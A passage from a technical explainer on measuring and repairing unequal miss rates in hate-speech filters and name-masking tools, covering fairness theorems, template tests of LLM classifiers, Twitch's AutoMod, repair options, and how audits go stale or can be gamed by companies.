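Operators often care about precision as well, because it determines how much of their moderators' time goes on false alarms. Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 that precision, the two error rates and the base rate are tied together. With $p$ for the base rate,

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{precision}}{\text{precision}} \times (1-\text{FNR})$$

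The formula follows from counting. Take 1,000 posts about each group, and a filter with an FNR of 20% and a precision of 80% for both. Hateful posts make up 20% of the posts about A and 10% of those about B:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts | 200 | 100 |
| Caught (FNR 20%) | 160 | 80 |
| Flags in total (precision 80%) | 200 | 100 |
| False alarms | 40 | 20 |
| Harmless posts | 800 | 900 |
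| **FPR** | 40 / 800 = 5.0% | 20 / 900 = 2.2% |

The FPRs have to differ. If the developers set both to 5% and kept the FNRs at 20%, the filter would raise 45 false alarms about B alongside 80 correct flags, and its precision for B would fall to 64%. When base rates differ, a filter that makes any correct flags can have the same precision, FNR and FPR in both groups only if it raises no false alarms.

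Kleinberg and colleagues proved a related theorem about calibrated scores. Scores are calibrated if, for example, 70% of the posts that score 0.7 are hateful in every group. If base rates differ between two groups and calibrated scores are imperfect, the average score must differ between the groups for hateful posts, harmless posts or both.

Both theorems allow a developer to equalise the FNRs, or even the FNRs and FPRs together. Hardt and colleagues call the second condition equalized odds, and *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* (2019) calls it error rate balance. Meeting it leaves precision unequal across groups. The theorems also allow the remaining differences to be small. With a precision of 98% and an FNR of 2%, the same base rates give FPRs of 0.5% and 0.2%, so the gap shrinks from 2.8 points to less than 0.3. A vendor therefore can't use an impossibility theorem to justify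 FNRs of 10% for one group and 40% for another.

*Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* measures precision and recall for each identity group, so a reader who also knows the share of hateful texts in each group can use the identity above to calculate the FPRs. Precision measured on one dataset may not hold on another, because it also depends on the share of hateful or toxic texts. On the balanced Civil Comments sample used by Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective's error rates imply a precision of 96%. If 8% of the comments were toxic, the same FNR and FPR would give a precision of about 68%.

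### When one group's cases are harder

Hartmann and colleagues could read a gap in error rates as bias only by assuming that no group's texts contained more borderline cases than another's. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) that assumptions like this are usually false, and that error rates are therefore a poor test of fairness.

Their alternative is to estimate as accurately as possible how likely each case is to be a true one, and then apply one threshold to everybody. Equally risky cases then get equal treatment. The threshold follows from the costs of the two errors. If correct decisions cost nothing, it is

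$$t = \frac{\text{cost of a false alarm}}{\text{cost of a false alarm} + \text{cost of a miss}}$$

An operator who thinks a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm should flag every post that has at least a 20% chance of being hateful. In the following example, the scores are accurate probabilities, the threshold is 20% and both groups have 200 hateful posts among 1,000:

| | Flagged posts | Unflagged posts | FNR | FPR |
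|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Group A** | 200 posts, 90% hateful | 800 posts, 2.5% hateful | 20 / 200 = 10% | 20 / 800 = 2.5% |
| **Group B** | 200 posts, 60% hateful | 800 posts, 10% hateful | 80 / 200 = 40% | 80 / 800 = 10% |

The filter misses four times as much of the abuse aimed at B because abusive and harmless posts about B are harder to tell apart, even though it holds both groups to the same standard and the base rates are equal. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. Whether a rule is the same for everyone depends on how it treats posts at the margin, close to the threshold, but an error rate also averages over posts far from it.

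Equalising the rates can produce many more false alarms. To cut B's FNR to 10%, the filter would have to flag 600 of the 800 posts with a 10% chance of being hateful. It would catch 60 more hateful posts but wrongly flag 540 more harmless ones, many of which might be written by members of B, and the FPR for posts about B would rise from 10% to 77.5%.

Corbett-Davies and Goel's main example is COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. In their data, police rearrested 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants for violent offences. If 25% were the right risk threshold for detaining someone, equal false positive rates would require thresholds of 17% for white defendants and 31% for Black defendants. (One sentence in the paper swaps these two figures, but the paper's conclusions fit only this order.) Courts would then detain some white defendants whose risk is below 25% and release some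 Black defendants whose risk is above it, which would put Black communities at greater risk if the victims of released defendants mostly live near them.

They also challenge the argument of Hardt and colleagues that such conditions push developers to gather better information about badly served groups. To reduce the higher FPR for Black defendants, they blurred the scores by averaging low-risk and high-risk people together. The FPR fell to match that of white defendants, but the scores were then barely better than random, with an AUC of 0.57. A low FNR can also come from a classifier that uses little information. In the HateXplain sentences that Hartmann and colleagues used for swapping terms, 97% of those naming Muslims were hateful. A filter that flagged all of these sentences based only on the word "Muslim" would have an FNR of zero for them.

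Error rates can also improve without making anyone better off. *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* notes that police could lower a risk tool's FPR by arresting more innocent people whom the tool then rates as low-risk. FNR can fall in a similar way. Suppose a filter misses 40 of 100 abusive posts about group B, and a troll campaign then adds 300 cruder posts, all of which the filter catches. B's FNR drops from 40% to 10%, but the same 40 posts are still online.

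Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) extended the argument in a longer paper with the same title. They found that decision rules built to satisfy the popular definitions are typically "strongly Pareto dominated", meaning another rule would serve every one of the decision-maker's goals better.

The best reply starts from an example in the original paper. A bank that judges applicants only by their neighbourhood can have perfectly calibrated scores and still turn down creditworthy Black applicants, because it ignores their incomes and credit histories. Similarly, a moderation filter that recognises slurs against A but not those against B gives posts about B middling scores. Those scores may be accurate given what the filter has learned, and the threshold may be the same for everyone, but a person who knew the slurs would sort the posts easily. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that a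 tool needs representative training data and good labels, so this reply corrects how people use their argument more than the argument itself.

A second reply is that a gap in FNRs matters whatever its cause. Forty percent of the abuse aimed at people in group B stays online. The objection may show that the developer didn't apply a double standard, but the auditor should still report how much protection group B gets.

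For text, the objection holds when the words alone don't determine the correct label. A sarcastic one-line post can be an attack from one author and a joke among friends from another, and a filter that sees only the line can't distinguish the two. If people attack B mainly in this way, even the best possible text-only filter will miss a larger share of the attacks on B, and lowering the FNR will block harmless jokes. Any remedy would have to come from information outside the post, such as the thread it replies to.

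The objection is much weaker when informed readers agree on the label and the filter still fails. This happens with unfamiliar slurs, dialects and smaller languages, and in nearly all name-masking. A reader who sees an unusual surname after "Dr" in a hospital note knows it's a name, so a tool that misses it could have been trained to catch it. An auditor can tell these failures from ambiguous cases by recalculating the FNRs on texts that annotators from the targeted group labelled unanimously. If B's rate is still far above A's on those texts, ambiguity doesn't explain the gap.

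Template tests avoid the objection almost entirely, because they change only the group's name. If the verdicts that Fasching and Lelkes collected from a system differ between groups, the system is therefore treating those groups differently.

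## Finding out why one group is missed more often

A filter can have a higher FNR for one group for two quite different reasons. The texts about that group may be harder, for instance because people attack it with insinuations instead of slurs. Or the filter may treat the same text differently when the group changes. Either way the group gets less protection, but a developer has to know the reason before trying to close the gap. More examples of insinuation won't help a filter that already recognises insinuations about every group but one. (Some causes are more mundane, such as an input limit that cuts off more of one language's text, or names that double as ordinary words.)

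### What a template test isolates

A template test separates the two explanations by swapping the group term and keeping the rest of the sentence fixed. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, turned this swap into a fairness measure. Their baseline toxicity model rated "Some people are gay" as 98% likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" as 2% likely. Only one word changed, so it must account for the gap. The high score was a false alarm, but swaps in hateful sentences can reveal misses in the same way.

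Comparing each group's misses with the average of the other groups on the same sentences, as Wang and Song did, gives the group's excess error. With $T$ for the set of hateful templates, $k$ for the number of groups, and $\text{miss}_{tg}$ equal to 1 if the filter misses template $t$ when it names group $g$ and 0 otherwise,

$$\text{excess}_g = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T}\left(\text{miss}_{tg} - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{h \neq g}\text{miss}_{th}\right)$$

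Four invented templates and three groups show how it works:

| Template | About A | About B | About C | B's result minus the average of A and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Caught | Missed | Caught | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| 2 | Caught | Missed | Missed | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 |
| 3 | Missed | Missed | Missed | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| 4 | Caught | Caught | Caught | 0 − 0 = 0 |

B's excess error is 1.5 / 4, or 37.5 percentage points. Template 3 adds nothing to this figure because it is hard whichever group it names. The measure is relative, and the excess errors of all the groups always add up to zero. C's is zero and A's is −37.5 points, although the filter does nothing special for A. A negative value can mean only that the filter does badly on another group.

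### HateCheck and its finding on women

Paul Röttger and colleagues published the HateCheck test suite in 2021 because the usual hate speech datasets had systematic gaps, and a good score on them could overstate how well a model worked. They reviewed earlier research, interviewed people from civil society organisations, and listed 29 things a filter should handle, such as hate with altered spelling, reclaimed slurs, and posts that quote hate to oppose it. The suite has 3,728 short English test cases, and its seven target groups are women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants.

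Wang and Song report that the classifiers in that first test, built on the language model BERT, made errors roughly twice as often on cases about women as on cases about other groups. A later study found a similar weakness in GPT-3.5.

### The same gap in newer models

Wang and Song went back to HateCheck in September 2026 with four large language models. They used the 421 templates that exist in identical form for all seven groups, 325 of them hateful and 96 not. All four models did well on the full suite by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of hateful cases a model gets right and the share of harmless ones. The last column gives the share of hateful templates for which the verdict depended on the group:

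| Model | Balanced accuracy | Excess FNR for women | 95% interval, in points | Verdict varied by group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hy4 Preview** | 0.959 | 8.3 points | 5.4 to 11.2 | 10.5% |
| **DeepSeek Flash** | 0.966 | 4.4 points | 2.3 to 6.6 | 6.2% |
| **GLM-5.3-Flash** | 0.965 | 1.6 points | 0.4 to 3.1 | 2.2% |
| **MiniMax M3.1 Flash** | 0.953 | 0.6 points | −0.1 to 1.5 | 0.9% |

Balanced accuracy doesn't reveal the gap. DeepSeek has the highest score and the second-largest gap, while MiniMax has the lowest score and no clear gap. Hy4 missed 32 hateful statements about women, roughly 10% of the templates, so its average miss rate for the other six groups must have been about 1.5%. The 32 misses covered 13 of HateCheck's categories, including altered spellings (9 cases), plain expressions of strong dislike (8) and profanity (4). Hy4 also missed hateful statements about immigrants more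 often than the rest, by 2.9 points (1.0 to 5.1).

Each model had to give a short reason with its verdict. Wang and Song sorted these reasons with fixed search patterns and compared the reason for each miss with the reasons for the versions the model caught. When the target was women, the models tended to describe the statement as personal. Hy4 described a sentence expressing disdain for "these women" as "strong personal dislike", but called the same sentence about "these trans people" hate speech. Hy4 had 30 templates available for comparison. In 22 of them, it denied that the missed version attacked a group or described it as personal, but cited the target's protected status in its reason for at least one other version. The same pattern appeared in 9 of 16 templates for DeepSeek and 4 of 6 for GLM.

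Wang and Song repeated the test with HateCheck's definition of hate speech in the prompt to check whether the lack of a definition explained the gap. The definition names sex as a protected characteristic. The excess for women fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points for Hy4 and from 4.4 to 2.6 for DeepSeek, and barely changed for GLM. Neither fall was statistically significant, though the intervals include an improvement of about 4 points. The remaining gaps were clearly above zero.

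The definition also caused Hy4 to miss 13 statements about immigrants that it had caught before, because it lists national origin but not immigration status. The excess error for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. Because excess error is measured relative to the other groups, these extra misses also lower the excess error for women. Thirteen misses in 325 templates raise the average of the other six groups by about 0.7 points, nearly half of Hy4's apparent improvement for women.

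GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. But 8 of its 13 false alarms about Black people were on statements with reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some of the groups. On the shared templates, the excess shrank to 3.6 points, with an interval from 0.2 to 7.8. Most of the original gap therefore came from harder texts, whereas the gap in misses for women remained on the shared templates. False alarms on the harder texts still matter to people who use reclaimed slurs about themselves and have their posts removed.

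All four models come from Chinese developers, and Wang and Song tested them only on short English sentences written for the test. The results are weak evidence of how often these models miss abuse of women on a real platform.

### When a swap changes the sentence

A template test assumes that every version deserves the same label. Garg and colleagues call the exceptions asymmetric counterfactuals. Their example is "That's so gay", which many people use as an insult, and "That's so straight", which hardly anyone uses that way. They expected such exceptions to be more common among toxic comments, because a comment that plays on a stereotype about one group often becomes harmless or meaningless when another group is substituted. They therefore concentrated on harmless comments, but an audit of misses has to use toxic ones.

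Mostafazadeh Davani, Omrani and colleagues (2021) give a plainer example in *Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection*. A sentence telling Mexicans to go back to their countries is still hateful if "Mexicans" is replaced with "Hispanics", but it no longer makes sense with "women". They also tested whether people could identify the group a post targeted when its name was removed. They picked 500 posts from Gab, a social network, for which a language model's likelihood score was higher with the original group than with any replacement. Three annotators chose the right group from four options 75% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. The original group ranked first in only 2.9% of the posts they examined.

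One remedy is to keep only swaps that a language model scores as at least as likely as the original sentence. These scores are only a rough guide. When annotators chose the better of two replacements, they picked the one the model scored higher 63% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. An auditor with a few hundred templates is better off having people read every version.

HateCheck's sentences are generic enough to avoid most of these problems, but perhaps not all. In one template, the speaker threatens to murder someone. DeepSeek and GLM both missed the version about "that woman" but caught the one about "that trans person". "That woman" is an ordinary way to refer to someone, so the threat need not have anything to do with her sex, whereas "that trans person" singles out the identity. HateCheck labels both as hateful, but a careful reader could reasonably apply that label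 only to the second, so part of the measured gap may reflect disagreement about labels. This can't explain the whole gap, because Hy4 also missed a sentence calling women in general "sickening", which can't be read as unrelated to their sex.

The wording of the templates can also change the measured bias. *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable* (Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh, 2022) reworded the templates of earlier studies without changing their meaning, and measured bias fell by as much as 81% on one task and rose by as much as 162% on another. A handful of templates offers almost no protection against this, though several hundred varied ones offer some. Templates may also exaggerate the size of a gap. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) found that traces of gender and age in models' internal representations were about half as strong in natural paraphrases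 as in the original templates. That study didn't count classification errors, so it is only a reason for caution about the size of a gap.

Finally, a filter can pass a swap test and still miss more of the abuse aimed at one group in practice. Garg and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which two groups appear in entirely different contexts. Suppose a filter catches accusations of crime but not sneers about intelligence, whoever the target is. Its excess error is zero because swapping the group's name doesn't change the result. But if people mostly accuse A of crime and mostly sneer at B's intelligence, the filter will miss far more of the abuse of B. Only real posts will show this difference, because the swap test puts both groups in the same contexts.

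### Whether to believe a model's reasons

Wang and Song treat a model's reasons as its stated standard, which may not be the one that produces its verdicts. They therefore do not conclude that Hy4 misses hatred of women because it classifies that hatred as personal dislike.

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, call such explanations plausible but "questionably faithful". They argue that a model writes its explanation in the same way as any other text, without access to the process that produced its verdict, and that it may explain a wrong answer coherently. Asking for an explanation can also change the verdict. Wang and Song's prompt puts the label first and the reason last, so the reasons may well be justifications after the fact.

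Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They asked 18 models for decisions on health, business and moral questions, then had other models predict what each would decide in a similar case, with and without seeing its explanation of the first decision. Seeing the explanations closed 11% to 37% of the gap between the accuracy of predictions made without them and perfect accuracy. A model's own explanations also improved predictions more than explanations by other models that had reached the same decision, which is evidence against the view that a model has no access to its own reasons.

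But 5% to 15% of the explanations led every one of the five predicting models to the wrong answer. One case is itself an identity swap. A car could stay on course and kill four men, or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to stay on course, citing a principle of not taking active measures. With the sexes exchanged, it swerved and killed the men. The principle can't have been what decided the matter. (In the one task for which Mayne and colleagues discuss sex, race and age in detail, predicting incomes, changes to these attributes made misleading explanations no more likely than usual.)

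A stated reason is a hypothesis to test. If Hy4 misses a sentence because it seems to concern one person, Hy4 should catch it when it is rewritten to concern all women. If Hy4 still misses the rewritten version, the explanation was wrong, or at least incomplete.

### Sorting the misses in natural texts

An auditor who has real posts instead of templates can't hold the wording constant, but can compare posts of the same kind:

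1. Take all the true cases, caught as well as missed. Misses alone have no denominator.
2. Have annotators sort them by explicit or implicit wording, length, dialect and topic, without seeing the filter's verdicts.
3. Calculate each group's FNR within each kind.
4. Where a gap remains within a kind, read the misses side by side with similar posts that the filter caught, and write templates to test whatever seems to differ.

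Applied to the invented filter, the sorting might give this:

| | Missed, group A | Missed, group B |
|---|---|---|
| **Explicit** | 40 of 800 (5%) | 4 of 40 (10%) |
| **Implicit** | 50 of 100 (50%) | 36 of 60 (60%) |
| **All** | 90 of 900 (10%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |

If the filter missed each kind of post about B as often as the same kind about A, B's FNR would be 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 50% = 32%. About 22 points of the 30-point gap therefore come from the larger share of implicit abuse aimed at B. The other 8 may come from the filter treating the groups differently, from a feature the posts weren't sorted by, or from chance, since the difference between A and B isn't statistically significant for either kind of post.

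Pfohl, Harris and colleagues give the theory behind this comparison in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025). Like Corbett-Davies and Goel, they argue that unequal error rates alone don't show that a model is poor. They add the condition that the sample must represent the population, or the auditor must know how the selection worked.

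Sorting can leave very few cases to compare. *ParsHate* (2026), a collection of 10,000 Persian tweets, has about 3,100 hateful ones. Its annotators labelled only 7% of these as implicit, a little over 200 tweets across all targets. Attacks based on gender make up about 2% of the hateful tweets, or about 60. If 7% of those are also implicit, an auditor has about four cases. In 35% of the hateful tweets, the group under attack isn't named, so an auditor couldn't study them by swapping group terms.

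The sorting is uncertain. Annotators of ParsHate agreed less about whether hate was implicit (a kappa of 0.51) than about whether a tweet was hateful (0.69). They disagreed most about cultural and historical allusions, largely because some recognised an allusion and others didn't. Language models can also make mistakes in this sorting. In *Algorithmic Fairness in NLP* (2025), models told to answer as someone outside the targeted group tended to overlook implicit stereotypes, especially about women and LGBTQ people.

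### What Twitch's filter responds to

An auditor can also swap something other than the group. Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, did this with AutoMod, the chat-screening tool that the live-streaming platform Twitch offers its streamers. Between December 2024 and January 2025, they sent posts from four research datasets through private channels. With the hate speech filters at their strictest, AutoMod flagged 22% of the hateful messages, an FNR of 78%. On the two datasets of implicit hate, it flagged only 6% and 7%.

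Shukla and colleagues suspected that AutoMod mainly looks for offensive words. A language model found no swear words in 89.8% of the misses. This fits the suspicion but doesn't confirm it, because most of the messages AutoMod caught might have lacked them too. For stronger evidence, they took 110 missed posts that were offensive but contained no slurs, and replaced each group's neutral name with a slur for that group. AutoMod caught all 110 edited posts.

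The reverse test, which used harmless sentences containing sensitive words, gave a matching result. The researchers had GPT-4o write the sentences using 20 sensitive words and phrases. One sentence, for example, said that all LGBTQ people should live freely. AutoMod blocked 89.5% of the sentences at a middle setting and 98.5% at the strictest, although Twitch's guidelines allow such words when the intent is clearly positive.

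This reliance on words also helps explain differences between groups. Some messages were blocked before they reached AutoMod, apparently because Twitch first checks them against a list of banned words. Shukla and colleagues switched off the filter for race, ethnicity and religion to see how much this earlier step contributed. The earlier step accounted for 37.4% of the recall on hate speech about Black people, but only 8.6% for Muslims and 6.1% for Jews. Two spellings of the n-word appeared close to 800 times among the blocked messages. A list like this applies the same rule to every group, but it protects a group best when attacks on it use a well-known slur. A template test that swapped only "Black people" and "Muslims" could easily miss the problem.

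Shukla and colleagues gave seven openly available language models Twitch's guidelines and a sample of 10,000 messages, half of them hateful. The models found between 72% and 86% of the hateful messages, while Twitch's AutoMod found 24%, so the texts weren't too hard to judge.

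## Repairing a gap and reporting the audit

The right repair depends on why the filter misses more of one group's cases. A filter that recognises abuse only by slurs needs new training data or a replacement. One that scores most abuse of group B just below its threshold may need only a lower threshold. Every repair also has drawbacks, which may be expense, more work for moderators, more false alarms or legal trouble, and the people who bear them aren't always the ones who benefit.

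### More varied training data

If a system misses names that were rare in its training data, developers can add more of them. Xiao and colleagues tried this on NeuroNER and spaCy, two of the name-removal tools from their hospital audit. They took 1,000 training texts, either medical records or Wikipedia articles, and filled them with names from one of two lists of 160. The diverse list had ten names from each of the audit's 16 sets, while the other had only very popular American names. They trained each tool five times on each of the four combinations of text and names, then tested it on 1,600 hospital notes containing names they had left out of training.

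| Training | NeuroNER: recall | NeuroNER: difference by race | spaCy: recall | spaCy: difference by race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No extra training** | 0.953 | 0.044 | 0.623 | 0.027 |
| **Medical records, diverse names** | 0.978 | 0.019 | 0.950 | 0.024 |
| **Medical records, popular names** | 0.865 | 0.065 | 0.737 | 0.094 |
| **Wikipedia, diverse names** | 0.943 | 0.041 | 0.830 | 0.071 |
| **Wikipedia, popular names** | 0.777 | 0.062 | 0.492 | 0.059 |

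The difference by race is again the groups' average distance from their combined recall, so 0.044 means 4.4 percentage points. Further training on medical records with diverse names cut NeuroNER's FNR from 4.7% to 2.2% and more than halved its racial difference. Training on the same records with popular names raised the FNR to 13.5% and widened the racial difference. NeuroNER had already learned from this collection of records before the experiment, so the names probably caused these changes. A team that tracked only precision would have missed the problem with popular names, because precision rose from 0.955 to 0.989 while the tool missed almost three times as many names.

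Recall for spaCy rose by over 0.3, but its racial difference fell only from 2.7 to 2.4 points, a change smaller than the standard error. When spaCy missed 38% of all names, a difference of that size was small by comparison. Now that it misses 5%, the same difference could mean FNRs of roughly 2.6% for two of the groups and 7.4% for the other two. Names from every group are probably missed much less often than before, but names from some groups may still be missed nearly three times as often as names from others.

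The training also slightly widened the gender gap, from 0.5 to 0.7 points for NeuroNER and from 0.3 to 1.2 for spaCy, so developers who repair a gap by race should recheck the other attributes. The test conditions were also fairly favorable, since the diverse training names and the test names came from the same 16 sets. The gains might be smaller for names from communities outside those sets.

Training data for name-masking is easy to make, because whoever inserts a name into a text already knows where it is. Examples of coded abuse take more work, because someone has to find real posts and annotators who understand the allusions have to label them. If developers train the filter on the posts it missed in the audit, it will probably catch those posts when they repeat the audit. They need new posts to test whether the improvement generalizes.

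### Lower thresholds and human review

Lowering a threshold needs no new data. Suppose the invented filter, which misses 90 of 900 hateful posts about A and 40 of 100 about B, also reads 8,000 harmless posts about A and 1,000 about B, and wrongly flags 2% of each. The table compares three repairs:

| | FNR, A | FNR, B | Gap | False alarms | Posts for people to read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No change** | 10% | 40% | 30 points | 180 | 0 |
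| **Lower threshold for everyone** | 6% | 28% | 22 points | 720 | 0 |
| **Human review of doubtful posts** | 6% | 28% | 22 points | 180 | 588 |
| **Lower threshold for B only** | 10% | 10% | 0 points | 460 | 0 |

Lowering the filter's threshold for everyone catches 48 more hateful posts and causes 540 more false alarms. The gap between the groups' false negative rates narrows by 8 points, but the ratio between them grows from 4 to about 4.7 because a larger share of group A's misses had scored just below the old threshold.

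Moderators could instead read the 588 posts that score between the old threshold and the new one. If they judged every post correctly, they would find the same 48 hateful posts without adding any false alarms, reading about twelve posts for each one found. But moderators make mistakes and, like the classifier, may make more of them for one group than the other. If they recognised all the abuse of A but only half the abuse of B, B's FNR would drop only to 34%.

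Neither repair catches the 28 hateful posts about B that score even lower. Those posts might contain the slurs that the filter has never learned. Moderators can find some of the posts by reading a random sample of low-scoring posts or following up users' complaints, but both methods are slow.

### Separate thresholds by group

Only the separate threshold closes the gap in this example. It catches 30 more hateful posts about B and adds 280 false alarms, so the filter now flags 30% of the harmless posts about B. Members of B may have written many of those harmless posts.

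Hardt and colleagues showed that an operator can equalise FNRs in this way without retraining the model. But the system then needs the group label for every decision, whereas an audit needs labels only for a test sample. A moderation filter would first have to identify which group a post is about. It would probably fail most often on coded posts, and would then apply the ordinary threshold to the posts that most needed the lower one. A name-masking tool would have to infer a word's ethnic origin before determining whether the word was a name.

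A recruiter could ask applicants for their race or sex, but would probably break the law by using the answer to set the threshold. The US Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to use different cut-off scores on employment tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Good intentions are not a reliable defence. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled that a fire department had discriminated illegally by refusing to promote white firefighters, even though it did so to avoid being sued over a test that Black and Hispanic candidates failed more often.

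The law is less clear for a moderation threshold that depends on whom a post is about. Such a threshold doesn't sort authors by race, though it may lead a platform to remove more harmless posts by authors of one race.

### Replacing the system

Sometimes a better system already exists. In the hospital audit, the open-source toolkit flair missed 2.6% of names and had an average racial difference of 0.6 points, without any extra training. After its best retraining, NeuroNER missed slightly fewer names but had a racial difference three times as large. The two tests used different numbers of notes and names, so the comparison is rough. Xiao and colleagues think flair did well because it uses large pre-trained language models and looks at the whole document.

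A small gap alone is a poor reason to switch to another system. Philter's miss rates, for example, were similar across racial groups but high in all of them. A new system may also bring new gaps. Google's service had a smaller average difference by race than NeuroNER but a larger one by gender (0.9 points compared with 0.1). Any replacement needs a full audit before anyone relies on it. Switching also means paying licence fees, integrating the new system and, in some cases, sending confidential records to an outside company.

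An operator can also keep the old tool and add a second one, masking whatever either finds. This helps less the more their misses overlap. If one tool misses 10% of B's names and the other misses 8%, together they will miss under 1% if their errors are unrelated, but 8% if the second tool misses only names that the first also misses. Names that are also English words are hard for many tools, so some overlap is likely. The combined system will also mask everything that either tool flags by mistake.

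Rewriting the prompt is the easiest repair to try for a filter built on a language model. It needs the same checks as any other repair, because adding a definition of hate speech to Wang and Song's prompt made one model miss more hate speech against immigrants.

### When a gap closes for the wrong reason

A developer can close the gap between A and B without helping anyone in B, by making the filter worse for A. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) calls this "levelling down". Methods for enforcing fairness typically equalize one rate, such as recall, across groups while keeping as much accuracy as possible. They often do this partly by worsening the rate for the group that had the better one, which doesn't directly benefit the other group.

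| | FNR, A | FNR, B | Gap | Total misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before any repair** | 10% | 40% | 30 points | 130 |
| **A made worse** | 40% | 40% | 0 points | 400 |
| **A made worse, B improved** | 20% | 20% | 0 points | 200 |
| **B improved** | 10% | 10% | 0 points | 100 |

All three repairs achieve equal opportunity and score perfectly on every measure of the gap, including FNED. Each group's false negative rate shows that one repair left 270 more hateful posts about A online and removed no more of those about B.

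Moving both groups to 20% is harder to judge. The filter catches 20 more hateful posts about B and misses 90 more about A. That might be defensible if a fixed team of moderators had shifted hours from posts about A to posts about B, because A's loss would have made B's gain possible. If the developers had made the filter ignore some of the abuse of A just to even out the figures, nobody would have gained from the extra misses.

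The retraining experiment shows that a small gap can accompany a higher error rate, although it did not aim to equalise the groups' rates. After training on Wikipedia articles with popular names, NeuroNER had a gender difference of 0.3 points, the smallest of its five versions, but it missed 22% of the names, compared with under 5% before the training. A report on a repair should therefore list each group's FNR before and after, and explain any rate that has gone up.

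### A model results table

The tables below show a full result for the invented filter. They add a small group C and some posts whose target the annotators couldn't identify.

| Group | True cases | Misses | FNR | 95% interval | False alarms among harmless posts (FPR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 900 | 90 | 10% | 8% to 12% | 160 of 8,000 (2.0%) |
| **B** | 100 | 40 | 40% | 31% to 50% | 20 of 1,000 (2.0%) |
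| **C** | 6 | 2 | Too few cases to judge | 10% to 70% | 1 of 60 (1.7%) |
| **Target unclear** | 40 | 12 | 30% | 18% to 45% | 12 of 400 (3.0%) |
| **All** | 1,046 | 144 | 14% | 12% to 16% | 193 of 9,460 (2.0%) |

| Detail | Entry |
|---|---|
| **System** | Filter version 4.1, as in use in October 2026 |
| **Threshold** | 0.5 for every group, the operator's own setting |
| **Counting unit** | One post |
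| **Texts** | Random sample of 10,506 posts, both flagged and unflagged |
| **Source of true labels** | Majority vote of three annotators who didn't see the filter's verdicts |
| **Source of group labels** | The same annotators' judgement of whom each post is about |
| **Gap between B and A** | 30 points (95% interval 21 to 40) |
| **Unresolved** | Group C |

The filter missed two of group C's six cases, which would give an FNR of 33%, but the interval is so wide that printing this figure beside the others would encourage a misleading comparison. Leaving the row out would be worse, since readers might assume the filter had passed the check for group C. The row for unclear targets shows that the annotators couldn't assign 40 of the true cases to a group and that the filter often missed those cases.

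For a name-masking tool, the auditor would count people or mentions of names, and would report precision instead of the FPR. The auditor should also explain how the audit treats partly masked names. If the auditor sampled some kinds of text more heavily than others, the report has to include the weights as well as the raw counts, and the intervals have to account for the weighting.

Published research rarely goes this far. *Can AI reliably detect online hate?* (Vergani, 2026) summarises a review by Aqsa Iftikhar and Ramesh Kumar Ayyasamy of 56 peer-reviewed studies on hate speech detection from 2017 to 2025. Only 20 of the studies (35.7%) fully reported an analysis of fairness or bias. That count includes every kind of fairness analysis, so the share that gave an FNR for each group is probably lower. Studies published after 2022 were about twice as likely to report a fairness analysis as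 earlier ones. Only 17 of the 56 fully addressed implicit hate, where many filters miss the most.

### How a result goes out of date

An audit covers one version of a system on one set of texts. Developers retrain models, operators move thresholds, and people invent new slurs, and any of these can change the FNRs. Ajarra and Basu (2026) point out in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* that a thorough audit can take several months, so the company may want to replace the model before the auditors finish.

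An earlier proposal allowed a company to update its model if the new version gave the same answers on all the audit cases. When the auditor has chosen those cases well, the model can hardly change. Ajarra and Basu suggest that the company tell the auditor which kinds of model it might switch to. The auditor then searches among them for models with the same fairness result as the audited model. In principle this works for any finite collection of candidate models, but they prove that it can't work for every infinite one.

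But their main results concern demographic parity. A new model could flag the same share of each group as the old model did and still miss more of the true cases in one group, so an auditor who cares about misses would have to check the FNRs separately.

A simpler option is for operators to rerun the labelled test set after every update. This takes little work because the labels already exist. The set needs new texts from time to time, since texts collected in 2024 can't be used to test whether a filter recognises a slur that appeared in 2026. It also becomes less useful once developers have tuned the filter on it.

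### How a company could cheat

Repeating the audit also makes it harder to cheat. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculated how far a company could change its model after passing. In their scenario, the company knows which cases the auditor checked. It then deploys a different model that gives the same answers on those cases and whatever answers it likes on the rest. Even if the auditor chooses the cases as well as possible, the company can widen the gap by at least

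$$\frac{N - m}{s}$$

where $N$ is the number of answers the company would change if nobody were checking, $m$ is the number of audited cases and $s$ is the size of the larger group. If $m$ is larger than $N$, the bound is zero.

Verma and colleagues derived this for demographic parity, but the argument relies only on counting cases, so it also works for misses if the dataset contains only true cases. Suppose each group has 1,000 true cases and the filter misses 10% of them. To open the widest possible gap, the company would catch the 100 cases about A that it used to miss and miss the 900 about B that it used to catch, so $N$ is 1,000. It could still create a gap of 80 points after an audit of 200 cases, or 20 points after an audit of 800.

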